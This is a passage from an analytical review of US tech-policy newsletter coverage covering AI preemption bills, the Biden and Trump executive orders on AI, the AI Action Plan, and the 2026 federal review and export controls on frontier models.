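| Length | Ten years; five in the Cruz–Blackburn deal | Three years |
| State laws blocked | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models |
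| State laws kept | Laws with criminal penalties; in principle, general laws | General laws, common-law claims, laws on the release and use of AI |
| Federal rules in return | None | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The moratorium would have blocked the entire law because it regulates AI models specifically and relies on civil penalties. New York would have had no federal rules to replace it for ten years.

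Under the 2026 draft, New York would probably lose its rules on safety plans, but similar federal rules would apply. The draft lets states regulate what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, so New York could argue that it may still require incident reports about models already on the market. If a court disagreed, companies would have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. New York's attorney general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. A New York law on how employers use AI in hiring would mostly survive the draft, whereas the moratorium would probably have blocked it.

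The bill's preemption covers the development of any AI model, but its new federal duties cover only frontier models, so a state could lose a rule on a smaller model with no new federal duty to replace it. The timing also favors developers, because preemption lasts three years from the day the bill becomes law, while companies have up to a year before their first plan and audit are due. The audit requirement expires on the same day as preemption unless Congress renews it.

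In the June 2026 roundup, Lau and colleagues accurately summarized the draft in one paragraph and named the California, New York and Illinois laws it would affect, but did not mention these gaps. They wrote in their introduction that civil society, AI safety advocates and labor groups had criticized the preemption clause, but quoted none of these critics on it. The only sponsor they quoted was Trahan, on the administration's export controls. They referred readers to Hendrix's Tech Policy Press interview, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, for her explanation of the bill.

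### The arguments over preemption

Most of these issues sum up the case for a national rule with the word "patchwork" but quote the case for state laws at greater length. Both cases are stronger than this coverage suggests.

A company that sells a model nationwide can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may set the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there. Conflicting requirements also cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness.

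The reply to the patchwork argument is that frontier laws conflict fairly little so far. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions and duties, and the main burdens fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The patchwork argument is more convincing for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses, but the 2026 draft would mostly leave those laws alone. The argument also supports replacing state rules with a federal one, which the 2025 moratorium did not do.

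Defenders of state laws point out that Congress has passed little AI legislation. AI is changing quickly and nobody knows which rules will work, so it is useful for several states to try different ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports another argument, that states already regulate many fields where AI is used, such as policing and education. A state can also correct a bad law without waiting for Congress.

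But if California gets a rule on how companies train models wrong, it can also harm developers and customers in other states. This is a good reason to regulate the development of models nationally and leave their use to the states, as Obernolte and Trahan tried to do. However, development and use are hard to separate. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises this problem, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that protects users in one state by requiring changes to a model's training before release.

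Even people who want federal rules disagree about whether the draft offers enough in return for overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempts too much. That seems right as long as preemption covers every model while the federal duties apply to only a few. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America rejected the draft more completely, saying it would let AI companies act "with impunity".

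By late 2026 the states were still putting their laws into effect. The law firm Proskauer reported that Colorado's attorney general had proposed rules in August to implement the state's AI Act. Illinois had enacted its frontier AI law in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In November, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York had opened registration for large developers ahead of the act's January 1, 2027 effective date.

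## How did his coverage report the AI policies of Presidents Biden and Trump?

President Biden signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and spent much of 2025 trying to remove rules that restricted the industry. In June 2026, he set up a federal review of frontier models and used export controls that led Anthropic to take two such models offline. Lennett co-signed the roundups on most of these events, but not those on the release of Biden's order.

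### Biden's executive order

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long. Its main requirement for companies covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the draft Great American AI Act. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training such a model, how they protected its weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry. Most of the order gave work to federal agencies. Biden asked NIST for testing standards and told the Commerce Department to advise on watermarks for AI-generated content.

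*October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan and Lau, 2023) described the agencies' tasks under President Biden's AI order but left out the reporting duty, which mattered most to the companies building the largest models. It described civil society groups' response as "largely positive". Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the order "a real step forward" and also asked Congress to legislate. Senator Ted Cruz said it "marks a retreat in U.S. leadership".

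A month later, Patlan and Lau reported that trade groups, including NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce, were worried about innovation, competition and the short public comment period. By then the White House budget office had drafted rules for the government's own use of AI. Agencies were looking for chief AI officers and needed more than 400 officials to fill all the posts.

### What he and his co-authors expected of the 2024 election

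Shortly before the 2024 election, Lennett co-signed *Perspectives on US Tech Policy After November* (Miller, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024), a report that discussed the future of Biden's executive order on AI. It drew on more than two dozen interviews from August and September. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and most interviewees expected Trump to roll back Biden's AI policy if he won.

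David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law defended the order, saying it had "moved the ball forward in fundamental and substantial ways". The authors wrote that several experts thought repeal could be disastrous. They noted that some people saw Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as overreach, but quoted no interviewee arguing for repeal. They also wrote that the order "can be read primarily as a security document". That observation looks better now than it may have in 2024.

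Among the interviewees, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress thought Trump might scrap the order but keep parts of it, such as the chief AI officers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought new safeguards were possible under Trump but expected Congress to lead on them. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant, expected Trump to present any policy as part of a race with China.

The monthly issues were vaguer. After the election, *November 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tolentino, Lau and colleagues, 2024) said that Trump's victory "could portend significant changes" on AI, cryptocurrency and privacy. It did not mention Biden's order. Its main AI item covered which bills Congress might attach to the defense bill before the year ended, and it gave more space to Trump's choice for chair of the Federal Communications Commission.

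In *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2025) focused on a report by a bipartisan House task force on AI, whose 24 members had consulted more than 100 people. Industry and civil rights groups mostly liked the report. Lau and colleagues thought it "unclear" how Trump would use it, although Jay Obernolte, one of the task force's leaders, said its members had already met the transition team. The roundup, published two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, did not mention the order either.

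### The revocation and what replaced it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. *January 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025) led with TikTok and covered the revocation in one bullet point, as part of an order that canceled more than 70 of Biden's orders. A second bullet point covered Trump's replacement AI order, whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

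They did not explain what had lapsed. The companies' duty to report on their largest models lost its basis because it had depended on Biden's order. The work agencies had done under that order did not disappear automatically. The AI Safety Institute still existed, as did its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the pilot of the shared research resource and the budget office's rules for agencies. Trump's order therefore directed officials to review everything done under the old one.

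The bullet point on the new order also merged two separate instructions. Lau and colleagues wrote that officials were to submit "an action plan to suspend or revise actions" inconsistent with the new policy. The order, as published in the Federal Register (2025), requires a review of Biden-era actions and, separately, an action plan to achieve the new policy as a whole. Readers of the roundup could easily have expected a list of cancellations, but the White House published a broad AI strategy in July.

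The January issue quotes no one for or against the revocation. Its reading list includes one article on the subject, a critical one titled "The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency". A separate short item mentions a letter to Congress in which nearly 50 companies and civil society groups supported the AI Safety Institute. The item does not connect the letter to the revocation, though the letter suggests that parts of the industry wanted to keep some of what Biden had built.

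In April the budget office issued two memos to replace Biden's rules on how agencies use and buy AI, and they preserved more of his approach than the revocation had suggested. In that month's roundup, Lau and colleagues explained that the memos kept the chief AI officers, as Conner had predicted, and special procedures for "high-impact" uses. But the memos covered fewer systems, required less risk management from agencies and encouraged spending on "American-Made AI". Lau and colleagues wrongly called the memos executive orders, but their comparison is clear and useful. They quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which were cautiously encouraged and wanted to see how agencies would apply the rules.

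### The AI Action Plan

The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. It is 28 pages long, according to a newsletter from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2025), and lists more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders to go with it:

- One barred agencies from buying AI models that, in its words, "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".
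- One sped up permits for data centers and other large AI projects.
- One promoted exports of American AI systems.

In the July 2025 roundup, Lau and colleagues presented the plan as part of a "sharp turn toward deregulation". They reported that it called for removing environmental and other federal rules, speeding up the military's use of AI and considering a state's "AI regulatory climate" in funding decisions. They quoted five supporters, including Anthropic, IBM and xAI, then three critics. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to provisions that would make it harder for states to document and reduce harms from AI. Cody Venzke of the ACLU pointed out that the Senate had just rejected preemption. Senator Ed Markey called the administration's action on "woke AI" unconstitutional and urged companies to reject it.

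This was one of the more balanced issues, but "deregulation" covers only part of the plan, which also dealt with research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and on making models more robust. The roundup hints at the plan's safety content only by quoting Anthropic, which welcomed stronger "safety testing and security coordination". Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* found the plan encouraging compared with "the regulatory apocalypse many feared", but warned that the safety research might be "little more than lip service".

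The coverage also missed some continuity on infrastructure. Biden had signed an order on AI data centers in his last week in office. Trump's order on permits revoked it but similarly emphasized faster permits and the use of federal land, according to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

### The review order of June 2026

Trump's next major order on frontier models went in a different direction. In April 2026, Anthropic told senior officials about Mythos, a model that could reportedly find and exploit software weaknesses. Officials worried that foreign adversaries would use similar models against American systems. In May, Lau and Frame, without Lennett, reported that the White House had drafted an order asking companies for access to new models up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed it on May 21, saying he didn't "want to do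 anything to get in the way" of the country's lead over China. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed the order.

He signed a revised order on June 2. Lau and colleagues, in the last issue with Lennett's byline, reported that it asked developers to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests to determine what models could do and which ones the review should cover. They would also set up a clearinghouse for companies and critical infrastructure operators to share information about AI and cybersecurity.

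Lau and colleagues wrote that Trump's order, "while formally voluntary", went further than "any prior federal intervention in the AI industry". That is true of access to unreleased models, but Biden's order had required companies to report their test results, whereas Trump's required nothing. They didn't make this comparison, but they noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger system, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous releases.

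### Two models taken offline

Less than two weeks after the order, government officials asked Amodei to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing the models for everyone.

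The Commerce Department then placed both models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology. Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users or foreign employees in real time, so it shut off public access worldwide. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center had anticipated something like this in 2024, when he told Miller and colleagues that export controls, traditionally for physical goods, were starting to "inch into" the control of information.

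Lau and colleagues quoted several objections. The legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued the government, saying the controls did "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that improvised decisions could weaken American leadership and let dangerous technology through. Dean Ball, the main author of the AI Action Plan, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Lau and colleagues disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal basis, and Representative Lori Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight."

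They quoted no official in defense of the controls. Some of the best evidence for the government's concern is elsewhere in the issue, in a short item on software updates. An earlier version of Mythos had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a month, and the cybersecurity agency had given civilian agencies 72 hours to fix the most dangerous kinds. If a jailbreak let anyone use that ability, a quick response would be reasonable. But the authors did not say what the jailbreak made possible, so readers could not tell whether Amodei was right to call it narrow.

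The government's first condition for lifting the controls is harder to defend. White House officials told Wired that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The department accepted less. On June 26 it restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, agencies and national laboratories, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company broke its commitments.

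### GPT-5.6 and the security memorandum

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models without restrictions, but at the White House's request it first limited them to a small group of vetted American organizations. Sam Altman told staff in a leaked memo that this was not the company's "preferred" method. The June issue does not give the government's reason. In July, after Lennett had left, Lau and colleagues attributed the request to cybersecurity concerns and reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had used the time for more tests. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" for a release. That is formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market after refusing a request.

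In June Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden memorandum centered on civil rights and privacy. It told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly restrict lawful government uses of their products. Lau and colleagues noted that many people thought the contract rule was aimed at Anthropic. Lau and Frame reported that in February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology after it resisted the Pentagon's demand to use its Claude model without such restrictions. The NSA reportedly kept access to Anthropic's Mythos under a waiver.

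The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the requirements for human judgment before the use of lethal force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that the memorandum's substance contradicted its promises on civil liberties. Two former security officials, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted Congress to put the weapons rules and a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Lau and colleagues included both reactions but again quoted no supporter. The closest thing to a case for the policy appears in a separate item, where CIA director John Ratcliffe compared frontier AI's emerging abilities to "digital nuclear weapons" and said that using such systems was critical.

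### How the account of the federal role changed

In January 2025, Lau and colleagues described Trump's orders as "a sharp pivot from the previous administration's approach". Seventeen months later, Lau and colleagues opened with "an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI". The June authors never mentioned that Trump had revoked an order with a reporting duty for the same kind of model. Set side by side, the three orders look like this:

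| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, January 2025 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked of developers | Mandatory reports on training and safety tests | Nothing | Voluntary access to models before release |
| What it asked of agencies | Write standards and guidance; receive the reports | Review Biden-era actions; write an action plan | Test models in secret; share information on software flaws |
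| Stated aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | AI dominance | Cybersecurity and national security |

The change was real, but the government was less hands-off in 2025 than "deregulation" implies. In April 2025 the White House blocked unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Lau and colleagues reported as a short item. By 2026 officials were applying the same kind of control to AI models. The aim of speeding up the government's own use of AI did not change. Thierer's forecast that Congress would lead on new safeguards had not come true by the time Lennett left, because all the measures that took effect in June came from the executive branch.

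In July the White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, and sent draft safety standards to the AI companies, according to Lau and colleagues. By the end of the month, the White House had not made the draft public, and members of both chambers of Congress had introduced bills that went further and would require testing before release and a way to shut down the most powerful systems.
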